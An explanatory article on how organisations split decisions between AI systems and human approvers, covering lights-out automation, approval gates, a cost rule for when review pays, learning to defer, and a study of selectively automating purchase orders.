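# Human approval and lights-out automation: how organisations divide decisions between AI and people

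## What do "human in the loop" and "lights-out" mean?

Human in the loop and lights-out automation are two ways of dividing decisions between a computer system and the people responsible for its results. With a human in the loop, the system proposes an action and a person must approve it before anything happens. In lights-out automation, the system decides and acts, and nobody reviews the individual decisions. This is also called "human out of the loop", and business writers call it "no-touch" or "touchless". Engineers also use the term "human on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in.

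"Human in the loop" and "lights-out" describe kinds of decision better than they describe whole firms. A supermarket chain may let software reorder toothpaste without human oversight but require a director to sign a warehouse lease. A firm that adopts AI therefore has to decide whether each kind of decision needs human approval, and most of the terms for this are older than the AI.

### From unlit factories to planning departments

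"Lights-out" was at first literal. *Japan builds factory with no workers* (Hazelhurst, 1981) described a plant in Oguchi, Japan, where the machine-tool maker Yamazaki had six people on each of two shifts and nobody for the eight hours after midnight. A conventional factory would have needed 250 workers a shift. A few years later, Yamazaki's American company, Mazak, ran its night shift in Florence, Kentucky, the same way. "We turn out the lights and go home," a vice president explained in the Los Angeles Times article *Employees Exit but Work Goes On*.

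At both plants, the machines tried to correct faults themselves and shut down if they couldn't. That rule probably did much to make it acceptable to leave the building empty, since a stopped lathe loses some hours of output and little else.

Ambitions soon exceeded results. Armstrong and Shah's *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots* recounts that in 1982 General Motors announced a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan, with a planned 4,000 robots. By late 1986 the company was delaying, cutting back or cancelling several key modernisation projects, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants*. Some factories do run unlit for weeks. The Japanese robot maker FANUC has had one since 2001, and its machines can work unsupervised for up to 30 days. But few plants run that way all the time. More often the machines work alone between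 shifts, and people set up the jobs and remove the finished parts.

The phrase then spread to supply-chain planning, which involves forecasting demand and deciding how much to buy, make and hold in stock. McKinsey's *The route to no-touch planning*, from August 2018, described a continuous, fully automated cycle that would replace weekly and monthly planning rounds. A year later, van Hove (2019), in *Autonomous or "Lights Out" Supply-Chain Planning*, used "lights out" for planning without human input, and thought that many technical hurdles remained. The consultancy EY now uses "lights-out operations" more broadly, to cover dark factories, touchless planning and autonomous warehouses.

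"Lights-out" changed meaning when it moved from factories to planning, where the missing people are those who would have decided what to buy or make, rather than machine operators. Shutting down when something goes wrong is also a poorer remedy for a planning system than for a lathe, because not placing an order is itself a decision, and it leaves a shelf empty some weeks later.

Many of the people who write about lights-out planning also sell it. EY's *Supply chain and operations* lists "Lights Out" Planning among the assets behind one of the firm's services, and McKinsey's article includes an invitation to learn more about its operations practice. A supplier commented under van Hove's essay, Supply Chain Trend's *Autonomous or ‘Lights Out’ Supply Chain Planning*, that touchless planning was already in use at Unilever, Johnson & Johnson and other companies, and offered to show him. Van Hove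 agreed only for "specific cases, in specific segments of the supply chain", and amended his last paragraph to match.

In *No-touch nonsense*, a column for a trade publisher, Lofvers was much ruder about the consultants. He argues that no simulation can capture a real supply chain well enough to plan it unattended, since most companies do not even know all of their suppliers' suppliers. He accepts automatic store replenishment because the necessary information already exists there, so his objection is to automating the planning of complex chains from end to end.

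The consultancies' own reports also suggest that fully automated supply chains are still uncommon. EY's *Lights-out operations* cites a survey of more than 450 supply-chain and operations executives in which only 28% of companies had reached even a "low-human-touch" supply chain, a looser standard than no-touch. BCG (2026) calls fully autonomous planning an aspiration and finds that most of the value today comes from more modest uses, such as better forecasting and exception handling. BCG also sells advice on this subject, which makes its concession more believable. Gartner (2025), the research firm, placed autonomous planning past what it calls the "Peak of Inflated Expectations" and advised companies to sort their planning decisions by type and fully automate only those where a person adds little.

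### The steps between manual and automatic

The three loop terms group together many finer degrees of automation. The classic scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology laboratory report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. An operator on a ship cannot easily steer every motion of a mechanical arm on the seabed, and has to leave part of the job to a computer. The scale has ten levels, according to how much is left to the computer. The right-hand column below adds today's names, which fit only approximately where one term gives way to the next.

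| Level | Who does what | Name today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides everything; the computer at most executes | Manual decision |
| 2 | The computer sets out the options | Decision support |
| 3 | The computer sets out the options and suggests one | Decision support |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | Decision support |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Human in the loop |
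| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it | Human on the loop |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job, then always tells the person | Human on the loop, in a weak form |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked | Lights-out |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it judges that the person should know | Lights-out |
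| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone | Lights-out |

Supply chain planners have a shorter scale. Bodenstab (2017), in *Gartner's Six Levels of Supply Chain Planning Autonomy*, a post on a planning-software vendor's blog, reports six levels that a Gartner analyst presented at a conference. They range from plain historical data to "non-optional automation", whose decisions planners do not review. The level just below the top is automation that handles a task unless someone intervenes, such as an automatic reorder point. An override occurs when a person changes or rejects the system's decision or recommendation.

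An example shows how much the arrangement matters. Suppose a wholesaler's software calculates that a warehouse will run out of printer paper in nine days, and that 400 boxes from the usual supplier would cover the need. At £18 each, the order comes to £7,200.

With a human in the loop, the software drafts the order and sends it to a buyer, who must approve it before it goes to the supplier. If she knows that a large customer is about to close an office, she may cut the order to 250 boxes. If she is on holiday and nobody stands in for her, the order is not sent and the paper may run out.

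With a human on the loop, the buyer gets a message that the order will go out at four o'clock unless she stops it. She has the same knowledge and power as a buyer in the loop, but if she does not look at the message, the 400 boxes are ordered anyway. Her job is now to watch, and researchers worried about that kind of job long before language models. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described automated workplaces whose operators had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

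In lights-out operation, the software sends the order as soon as it has calculated it, and the buyer can see it only afterwards, as a line in a monthly report. The firm still has some control, because a manager agreed in advance that reorders from existing suppliers below, say, £10,000 could go out without review. A rule like this, which allows a whole class of actions without case-by-case approval, is a pre-approval. In EY's description of autonomous planning, the system carries out pre-approved actions within set policies, and high-impact or ambiguous decisions go to people. By the definitions above, that is lights-out automation for some decisions and a human in the loop for the rest.

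"On the loop" is used just as loosely. In *From human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop* (Supply Chain Management Review, 2026), the academics Saravanan Venkatachalam and Arunachalam Narayanan apply the newer label to a planning system. The system changes who notices the problem, but planners still approve each recommendation before anyone acts on it, and the article says at one point that the framework keeps "humans in the loop". Readers who see either term in a contract or sales presentation will learn more by asking what happens when the person does not reply.

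### What an approval process consists of

An approval gate is a point in a process where an action waits until an authorised person accepts or rejects it. Setting one up requires a proposer, which may be a person or a system, and an approver with stated authority, usually up to some limit. A trigger determines which actions have to wait, such as those above a set amount or involving a supplier the firm has never used. The approver has a time limit, after which a default applies, and the request may lapse, go ahead, or move to somebody else. The default is easy to forget when drawing up the procedure, but it determines what happens to requests that time out while the approver is away. The gate also needs a record of who proposed the action, who approved it, when, and on what information.

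Firms used these arrangements before they had AI. The most common is a spending limit by rank, which large organisations set out in a document often called a delegation of authority. In a hypothetical firm, a team leader might approve purchases up to £5,000, a department head up to £50,000 and the finance director up to £500,000, with anything larger going to the board. A request above one person's limit is escalated to the next person up. "Escalation" also describes a system passing a decision to a person.

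Payments usually get a stricter control, under which one person enters the payment and another releases it. Banks call them the maker and the checker. Neither can send money alone, so fraud requires the two to collude, and a mistyped account number goes through only if both miss it. These protections depend on the checker reviewing each payment, because releasing it without looking only adds a second name to the record.

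The usual measure of whether a reviewer is really checking is the catch rate, the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops. The reviewer can be a person or software. If 50 wrong payments reach a reviewer in a year and she stops 20 of them, her catch rate is 40%. That rate can fall because of approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny that follows many approval requests, even if the written procedure stays the same.

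How much a missed error matters depends on the action. Reversibility is how quickly, cheaply and completely someone can undo it. The wholesaler can cancel its paper order for free in the first hour, perhaps for a fee the next day, and not at all once the boxes are on the shelf and the invoice is due. An affected party is anyone, inside or outside the organisation, who gains or loses by a decision. In this case, the affected parties are the supplier, the warehouse staff who must find room for 400 boxes, and the customers waiting for paper. A customer commitment is a price, delivery date, refund or other promise on which a customer may rely. If a salesman has told a customer that the paper will arrive on Thursday, cancelling the order may break that promise.

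### What AI agents change

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that is given a goal, then plans and carries out the steps to reach it, using other software as tools. Earlier automation mostly followed steps that people had written. Even the lights-out supply plan that van Hove imagined in 2019 needed if-then-else instructions for a shortage or a broken machine. A manager could read such instructions, approve them once and know fairly well what would follow.

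A manager knows an agent's goal and tools but has to guess how it will pursue the goal. An agent told to prevent a stockout might buy more paper, move stock from another warehouse, pay for faster freight, or write to a customer to postpone a delivery. A rule that a person must approve purchase orders would apply only to the first of these.

Many automated steps can precede a single human approval, as in a case Venkatachalam and Narayanan describe in Supply Chain Management Review. Five days into the month, a monitoring agent at a consumer-goods manufacturer detected that orders in the eastern region were running more than 5% above plan and that a competitor seemed to have run out of stock. It had a second agent revise the forecast for that region alone. A third simulated the inventory and projected a stockout within 14 days, with service levels falling from 96% to just over 80%. A fourth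 compared the remedies, rated expedited production as slow and costly, and recommended moving 1,000 units from a central warehouse. The planners then received an alert with the recommendation, its costs and a confidence level. The process took hours, whereas Venkatachalam and Narayanan expect that a conventional review would have found the problem weeks later.

They do not name the manufacturer, and they advocate the design, so the story is an illustration rather than a test. It still shows what the planners approved, which was a transfer of 1,000 units. What counted as an anomaly, which forecast to revise and which remedies to compare were all settled before the alert reached the planners, who read about them in a summary that another agent had written.

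The same agents drew on three business systems: enterprise resource planning (ERP), which holds a company's orders and accounts, and the systems that run its warehouses and transport. Reading from these systems is fairly safe. But for full automation, as Supply Chain Trend pointed out in 2019, the software must also write its decisions back as live production and transfer orders. An agent that can write to several systems can cross boundaries that older controls relied on. If one agent has the log-ins of both the maker, who enters payments, and the checker, who releases them, the record will show both steps for every payment even though no second party looked at any of them.

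Speed also limits human approval. An agent that makes one decision a second makes 28,800 in an eight-hour day, while a person who spends a minute on each can review 480. A firm that wants a person to approve every decision must slow the agent to a sixtieth of its pace or hire sixty reviewers.

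## When is a human approval worth its cost?

Every approval costs the firm money, but it saves money only when the reviewer stops a wrong action. Whether it is worth the cost depends on how often the system errs, what an error costs and how good the reviewer is. A short inequality combines these factors. It is rough, since firms often have to guess at the numbers, but it exposes some common mistakes about oversight.

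### The rule for a single decision

Suppose a firm's software pays supplier invoices, and the firm is deciding whether a clerk should approve each payment first.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a proposed payment is wrong | 2% |
| L | Loss if a wrong payment goes through | Varies |
| q | The clerk's catch rate | 50% or 15% |
| c | Cost of the clerk's time for one review | $2 |
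| d | Cost of the delay | $1 |
| f | Share of right payments that the clerk wrongly rejects | 0, then 5% |
| B | Cost of each wrongful rejection | $40 |

If nobody reviews the payment, the expected loss is p × L. If the clerk reviews it, the firm pays c + d whatever happens. She misses a share 1 − q of the wrong payments, so an expected loss of p × (1 − q) × L remains. She also rejects some payments that were right, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × f × B. Review pays when the total with the clerk is lower than the total without her. Subtracting p × (1 − q) × L from both sides gives:

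p × q × L > c + d + (1 − p) × f × B

The left side is the loss the clerk can expect to prevent, and the right side is the cost of her review.

If a clerk never rejects a correct payment and catches half of the wrong ones, review is worth its $3 cost when 0.02 × 0.5 × L exceeds $3, that is, when an error would cost more than $300. If she catches only 15% of the wrong payments, the threshold rises to $1,000. If she also rejects 5% of the correct payments, at $40 each in phone calls and late fees, each review costs another $1.96 on average, and the two thresholds rise to $496 and about $1,650.

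L is the loss from an error, which can differ greatly from the size of the payment. Paying the right supplier's $50,000 invoice a day early costs the firm a little interest, while $400 sent to a fraudster is probably gone. Organisations that set spending limits by rank use the payment amount to estimate the loss because the amount is printed on the request.

### The loss that remains

The inequality shows whether review is better than no review, but not whether the action is safe after review, because the remaining loss, p × (1 − q) × L, dropped out of the calculation.

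Suppose each payment has a 2% chance of containing an error that would cost $1 million, an expected loss of $20,000. A clerk who catches 15% of errors reduces that loss by $3,000, so her review is well worth the $3 it costs. But an expected loss of $17,000 remains on every payment she approves. Raising her catch rate to 50% would save another $7,000 per payment, enough to pay for a phone call to the supplier, a second reviewer or a separate software check. If no better check exists and the firm expects to gain less than $17,000 from the payment, it should forbid the payment.

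A weak reviewer can also make the case for automation look stronger than it is. On a payment where an error would cost $600, the clerk who catches 15% of errors prevents an average loss of $1.80, but her review costs $3. The firm could conclude that the payment is suitable for lights-out operation, but the calculation shows only that this clerk's review is not worth its cost. Without another check, the firm would still lose an average of $12 per payment to errors. A software check that cost ten cents and caught half of the errors would reduce that loss by $6.

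The inequality also applies to each decision separately, so it doesn't account for the clerk's limited attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a study of filters that decide which actions of an AI coding agent need approval, treats human attention as a budget to divide among the actions. Suppose the firm makes 100 payments a day on which an error would cost $5,000, and 300 on which it would cost $800. If the clerk catches 50% of errors, all 400 payments pass the $300 test. But if she can keep up that rate for only 100 payments a day, and catches 15% when she has to review all 400, then reviewing everything gains the firm $1,020 a day after costs, compared with $4,700 for reviewing only the 100 large payments.

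*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds that limit, the firm would slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

Errors can also spread from one action to the next, which favours more review than the single-decision rule suggests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose later actions build on earlier mistakes, so the expected harm per unreviewed action rises with the share of actions left unreviewed. If errors did not spread, the lowest-cost policy would be to review every action when the expected harm of an action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and none otherwise. When errors do spread, reviewing only some actions can cost least. In one example the harm is only a third of the review cost, yet the best policy still sends about a fifth of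 the actions to a person. That fraction depends on how fast errors are assumed to spread, and the model counts no loss on reviewed actions, which means it assumes reviewers catch every error.

### The grid of consequence and reversibility

A manager introducing a new agent seldom has figures for p and q, but may find two questions easier to answer: how bad would the consequences of an error be, and how easily could someone reverse the action? Sandhya Arun, chief technology officer of the IT-services company Wipro, poses these questions in an opinion piece for the Financial Express. She wants managers to answer them separately for each action, because one workflow may contain decisions with very different risks. The treatments below are hers, with examples added.

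| Consequence | Reversibility | Treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | A person authorises the action | Signing a five-year warehouse lease |
| High | High | The agent may act within limits, if detection and rollback are robust | Changing the reorder settings of a whole warehouse |
| Low | Low | Narrow permissions and checks before the action | Deleting an old draft that has no backup |
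| Low | High | The agent acts alone within tested limits | Assigning a cost code to an invoice |

The lease and the cost code are easy cases. A mistake in the lease binds the firm for years, and a day's delay for a signature hardly matters. A wrong cost code takes a few seconds to correct, so almost any review would take more time than it saved.

The warehouse settings are harder because someone has to notice an error before anyone can reverse it. Suppose wrong settings would cost $10,000 if left in place and $50 if reversed in time. If the firm notices 95% of such errors in time, the expected loss per error is $547.50. If it notices half, the expected loss is $5,025. With the invoice example's figures for p, c and d, a loss of $547.50 justifies review only by the better clerk, while a loss of $5,025 justifies review by either. An undo button is therefore much less useful to a firm that checks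 its settings once a quarter. Arun also warns that reversing an action may not repair the harm it caused.

Software can often check actions like deleting the draft. It can block the deletion of any file opened this week, or limit the agent to one folder. Paying a person to approve hundreds of such deletions would cost more than the drafts are worth, even though nobody could recover the drafts.

Designers of AI agents use the same two questions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that classifies actions by reversibility and impact. The gate first blocks forbidden actions, then approves low-risk actions automatically, and sends the rest to a person. Blocking is a useful addition to Arun's four treatments because it covers actions that are too dangerous to allow even with the available reviewer.

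The grid omits the error rate, which can matter more than either of its two questions. A firm that uses the grid alone will treat two actions in the same cell alike, even if the system gets one wrong once in a thousand times and the other once in ten. If a review costs $3 and catches half of the errors, reviewing the first action saves money only if an error would cost more than $6,000, while reviewing the second saves money if an error would cost more than $60.

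The grid also omits reviewer quality. If reviewers catch 15% of errors, "A person authorises the action" lets through 85 of every 100, even though it sounds like the strictest of the four treatments. The grid doesn't show how many parties an action affects, either. A manager may rate the consequence as low because the firm would lose little, when most of the loss would fall on a supplier or a few thousand customers.

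Other guidance adds some of the missing factors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends referring actions to a person when they are new to the system, when they reach outside the organisation or when the system has low confidence in them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the sensitivity and complexity of the action. The grid is still a reasonable way to start sorting a long list of actions, provided the firm later replaces its impressions with measured error and catch rates.

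### From the reject option to learning to defer

Engineers studied a version of this problem decades before AI agents existed. Chow (1957) looked for the best way to design a machine that read printed characters and could reject doubtful ones. He assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, then sought the rule with the lowest expected cost. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) related a system's error rate to the share of cases it rejects.

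The result, now known as Chow's rule, sets the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of a rejection at a fraction c. The machine should reject a case when the probability of its best answer is no higher than 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question with c = 0.2. The machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no if it is below 20%, and otherwise gives no answer. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a later version in which the cost of rejection can vary from case to case, as it would for a firm whose approvers are busier at the end of the month.

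Chow's rule is a special case of the inequality for approvals. If the reviewer catches every error and never rejects a right action, review is worth its cost when p × L exceeds that cost, which is Chow's condition with L set at 1. Using the rule therefore amounts to assuming that whoever receives a case the system declines to decide will get it right. That may be reasonable when a clerk has to read a smudged digit, but it is optimistic when the clerk has to spot a forged invoice.

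Learning to defer, a line of research from the late 2010s onwards, dropped that assumption. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) trained a classifier, which predicts the answer, together with a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or a human expert should answer. The best possible rejector defers when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right on that case.

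This can give quite different results from a confidence threshold. Suppose a firm sends a person every case on which the system is less than 80% likely to be right. If the system has a 70% chance of being right on a case and the person has 65%, the firm sends the case to the person and is slightly less likely to get it right. If the system has a 90% chance and the person, who knows the supplier, has 97%, the firm leaves the case to the system and again loses accuracy.

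The comparison is simple to state but can be hard to learn from data. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Who Should Predict?* that earlier methods could miss a good pair of classifier and rejector (the model that decides which cases go to a person), even when an error-free pair existed. They also proved that finding a good pair is NP-hard for a simple class of models, so no known method can guarantee a quick answer as the problem grows.

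The expert's ability also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. False alarms therefore rose from about 17 to 28 in every 100 healthy cases, which is a rise in f in the inequality. If the invoice clerk's wrongful rejections rose by as much and she still caught half of the errors, the loss needed to justify her review would rise from about $980 to $1,410 by late morning.

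Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks an expert's recent record and defers to the expert less when that record worsens. It beat standard methods on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the expert was simulated in every test. The system also needs fairly prompt feedback on whether the expert was right, and the results of many business decisions aren't known for months.

### An experiment on dividing cases

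Much of this work measures a person's accuracy and then plans around it, but people may work differently when they see the machine's opinion. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026), a study by economists at MIT and Wharton, develops a way to allow for this change and tests it on fact-checking.

The method depends on one curve, V(x). For each probability x that the AI assigns to a statement being true, V(x) is the share of cases that people classify correctly after seeing x. If the AI decided alone, it would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. At each value of x, the designer compares these two accuracy rates and gives the case to people or to the AI, whichever is more accurate. The designer doesn't need a theory of why people respond as they do, because V already includes the effects of their effort, bias and knowledge.

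In the first stage, 1,501 online participants each judged whether 30 statements derived from Wikipedia were true, in July 2024. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They also saw a probability that each statement was true, based on GPT-4o, then a leading model. People were right 62% of the time when that probability was near 50%, making them more accurate than the AI. They would have done better to follow the AI when the probability was below 33% or above 69%.

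The second stage, with new participants, compared five policies. The table adds the calculated accuracy of the AI alone.

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide every case without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide every case and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide every case and see one of three coarse signals | 72.5% |
| The AI decides every case | 73.3% |
| The AI decides the confident cases, and people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
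| The AI decides the confident cases, and people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

An approval gate on every decision most resembles the second row, in which a person sees the AI's view and makes the final decision. That arrangement was about a point less accurate than the AI alone. Dividing the cases between people and the AI did better than either, and showing people the AI's probability as well added almost nothing.

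The participants' main problem was overconfidence in their own judgement. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the participants' neglect of the AI's advice would have added 0.1 points. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. Professionals may behave differently, since earlier work found that radiologists gave too little weight to the AI but were not overconfident.

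The 2026 revision estimates the effect of using a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which classified 86.4% of the statements correctly. The best policy would then send 13.9% of cases to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and its accuracy advantage over full automation would shrink from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. Out of 1,000 statements, people would judge 139, and about four more answers would be correct than under full automation. At the first-stage average of 47 seconds a statement, each extra correct answer would take nearly half an hour of human work. Letting people decide every case with Sol's help would lower accuracy to 83.0%.

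These last figures are calculated from the 2024 participants' behaviour, and nobody has yet observed people working with the newer model in this experiment. The task also counts every error equally. A firm that loses $50 from one kind of mistake and $50,000 from another can't use the 33% and 69% thresholds, and four extra correct answers could easily be worth half an hour each if they prevented the $50,000 kind. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that adding a person to every decision can only help.

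### Why stated confidence is a poor trigger

Many designs for AI agents use the system's confidence to decide when to call a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical rule: escalate if the estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if its cost exceeds the agent's spending limit. Other software can check the second and third conditions, but the first is reliable only if the estimate is accurate.

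A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the results, so that about 90% of actions scored at 90% turn out to be right. Suppose the invoice software reports 98% confidence but is right only 90% of the time. The firm believes that p is 2% and, given that its clerk catches half of the errors, sets its review threshold at a possible loss of $300. The true p is 10%, so the threshold should be $60. Payments with a possible loss between $60 and $300 therefore go out without the review they should have had.

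Chow's rule has the same weakness. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule does not give the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that exact probabilities are impossible to obtain in practice.

A firm can recalibrate a model's scores if it has a record of outcomes. Agarwal and colleagues scored each statement by how much probability GPT-4o gave to "true" rather than "false" as its next word. Using almost 42,000 labelled statements, they sorted the scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true. A firm with a few hundred past decisions would have to use far fewer bins, and would need to repeat the exercise when the system or its work changed.

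How the firm obtains the score matters too. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to state a probability in words, the resulting classifications were right 67.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% when they used its next-word probabilities. Answering "true" every time would have been right about 66% of the time. The stated numbers often appeared to be rounded, and recalibration can't recover distinctions lost in rounding.

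Even a well-calibrated confidence score describes an average over similar cases. The wholesaler's software may be right on 98% of its paper orders and still have no record that one large customer is about to close an office. The buyer knows about the closure, but software that sends her only the orders below a confidence threshold won't send her this one, because nothing in its data looks unusual.

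### When partial automation is cheaper

So far p has been fixed, but a firm can pay to reduce it. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) ask how much accuracy is worth buying. In their model, from MIT, IBM and the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, a firm can leave a task to people, automate part of it or automate all of it.

The argument depends on diminishing returns. More data, training and computing power make a model more accurate, but each further improvement costs more than the last, while the savings in labour grow more steadily. A firm should stop paying for more accuracy when the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves, which may happen well before the system can do the whole task.

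Li and colleagues measure the labour an AI saves by how much it reduces uncertainty. If a zoologist has to identify an animal from 500 equally likely species and software narrows the list to five, uncertainty falls by about 74% on their logarithmic scale. They assume that human working time falls by the same proportion. Experiments on reaction times support this assumption for simple choices.

To quantify the model, the researchers trained image-recognition systems in 80 configurations, surveyed 3,778 people about error rates in jobs they knew, and studied 420 visual tasks across the American economy. If each firm had to build its own systems, automation would be worthwhile for tasks that account for 10.8% of the pay for this visual work, with 8.4 percentage points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. But if one provider could serve the whole economy and spread the development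 cost over every user, full automation would be cheapest for tasks that account for 95.8% of that pay.

That second result partly conflicts with the paper's conclusion that partial automation is often the best long-run arrangement. The conclusion holds for a firm that builds its own system, but a firm that rents a model used by thousands of others is closer to the shared case. In the intermediate case, where the provider serves one industry group, the difficulty of the task still matters. Airport security screeners, who mostly sort images into a few categories, could hand over 24% of their working time, nearly all of it through full automation. For zoologists, who may face more than 250 categories, the figure is about 6%, all of it through partial automation.

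The calculation covers only computer vision, and extending it to language models is an argument by analogy. The calculation requires the AI to match the usual human error rate but puts no price on individual errors. It therefore treats two tasks with the same error rate and wage bill identically, even if a mistake leads to a rescanned suitcase in one and a missed weapon in the other.

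## How far can low-impact decisions be fully automated?

Routine purchasing is a good test because a large manufacturer places thousands of small orders and can check later how they turned out. Imdahl, Schmidt and Hoberg (2025), in *Targeted Automation and Sustaining Human-AI Learning*, studied four years of such orders at one manufacturer. Their method would let software send about 84% of the orders without a planner looking at them.

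The 84% figure means little unless we also know how much of the planners' useful work survives automation. A firm that chose 84% of its orders at random and automated them would lose 84% of whatever its planners contribute.

### Choosing the orders that a planner should see

At this manufacturer, software recommended each order and a planner could change it. The data cover more than 475,000 order decisions, according to *Human in the Loop 4.0* (2026), a press release carried by the German science news service idw. The release calls the company a commercial vehicle manufacturer with annual revenues above €4 billion, while the journal abstract calls it a large manufacturer of materials-handling equipment. Both descriptions could fit a maker of forklift trucks, but neither source names the company.

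Planners changed 3.5% of recommendations, according to Imdahl (2023) in *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making*, a set of slides on an earlier version of the work. Imdahl seems to count about 40% of those changes as improvements. At those rates, planners review about 71 recommendations for each one they improve.

The researchers first trained classifiers on past orders to predict whether a planner would improve a given recommendation. They then set a threshold for the predicted chance of improvement. Orders above it wait for a planner, and the rest go out automatically.

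As in learning to defer, a person gets the orders where she is likely to help, which may not be the ones where the software's confidence is lowest. Imdahl says something similar in the press release, that the firm has to predict where people can contribute and not just leave them the difficult decisions.

If the firm automated 84% of recommendations at random, it would keep about 16% of the useful changes. Imdahl and colleagues report keeping three times more. If that means three times as many, planners would still make about 48% of their useful changes while reading fewer than a sixth of the orders. At the rates given in the slides, they would improve one in every 24 orders they read, instead of one in 71.

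The other half of the useful changes would be lost. Human intervention adds little benefit to the average automated order, as the press release suggests, but with so many orders the small benefits add up.

The firm also avoids some unhelpful changes. In the earlier version, the method automated just over 70% of orders. Planners changed 5.9% of the remainder, and 47% of those changes were improvements. Per 100,000 orders, automation would reduce useful changes from 1,400 to about 830 and unhelpful ones from 2,100 to about 940. Whether the firm gains overall depends on how much each change was worth, which the counts don't show.

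### The newsvendor threshold

Imdahl and colleagues based the threshold on the structure of the newsvendor problem, a standard model in inventory theory. A newsvendor has to buy the day's papers before she knows how many she will sell. *The Nonstationary Newsvendor with (and without) Predictions* (An, Li and Moseley, 2023) summarises the classic version, in which she does know how likely each level of demand is.

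If a newspaper seller pays $1 for a paper that sells for $3 and is worthless the next day, she misses $2 of profit for each paper she is short and loses $1 for each one left over. She should keep adding papers as long as the chance of selling the next one is above one third, so she will have enough on about two days in three.

In purchasing, the firm has to decide how many planner reviews to "stock". With too few, it misses useful changes, and with too many, it pays planners to read orders that were already fine. Imdahl's slides use three quantities, given here with v for the first to keep it apart from the error rate p in the cost rule for approvals:

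- v is the value of a change that improves an order.
- s is the average cost of showing the planner an order that she does not improve, apart from her time.
- c is the cost of her time for one order.

One review too few costs the firm v − c, and one too many costs s + c. If π is the chance that the planner will improve the order, showing it to her pays when:

π × v > (1 − π) × s + c

which is the same as:

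π > (s + c) / (v + s)

For example, suppose a useful change is worth $60, s is 50 cents and the planner's time costs $2. The threshold is then $2.50 / $60.50, or about 4.1%, so a planner should see an order even if there is a 95% chance that she will not improve it. If useful changes were worth only $30, the threshold would be about 8.2%, and the firm could automate more orders.

Imdahl writes the condition as a ratio. At the best threshold, the number of orders the planner fails to improve for each one she improves should equal (v − c) / (s + c), which is 23.2 in the first example. With this ratio, a firm can find the best threshold by counting past orders at each score, even if the scores are not accurate as probabilities.

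The firm still has to estimate the value of a useful change, and for some orders that is guesswork. A planner who brings forward an order for a $4 bolt may save a few cents in freight or prevent a day's stoppage on an assembly line. With one average value for v, the method treats both cases alike. A cautious firm could calculate separate thresholds for parts whose shortage can stop production.

### How automation starves the model

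When a planner reviews an order, the firm learns whether she would have changed it and, some weeks later, whether the change helped. The firm doesn't get this information when the software sends the order by itself, so at 84% automation it has it for only 16 orders in every 100. Those 16 are a poor sample of the whole because the classifier chose them for review.

Suppose a supplier of hydraulic hoses has delivered on time for years. Planners have never needed to change the orders placed with it, so the classifier estimates a 1% chance that a planner would improve one, and the firm automates them. Then the supplier begins to deliver late. A planner who heard about this would order earlier, but no planner sees the orders, so no corrections reach the training data and the estimate stays at 1%. The classifier can still appear accurate, because the firm has no record of the changes planners would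 have made.

Imdahl and colleagues deal with this by including the value of learning when they set the threshold. A planner's correction improves today's order and gives the model an example for its next round of training. In the invented figures above, if each useful correction were worth another $20 as training data, v would rise to $80 and the threshold would fall from 4.1% to 3.1%. Planners would then see more orders than today's savings alone would justify. In the study, the models kept their predictive performance over time, even though outcomes were unavailable for automated orders and the data changed substantially.

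A lower threshold doesn't help with the hoses, since 1% is still below 3.1%. To catch cases like this, the firm could also send planners a few low-scoring orders at random, though it would learn slowly. On the rates above, planners could have improved roughly nine in every 1,000 automated orders. If they checked 1% of 84,000 automated orders, they would review 840 and find about seven to improve. The hoses might not be among them, but a supplier with many orders would probably turn up before long.

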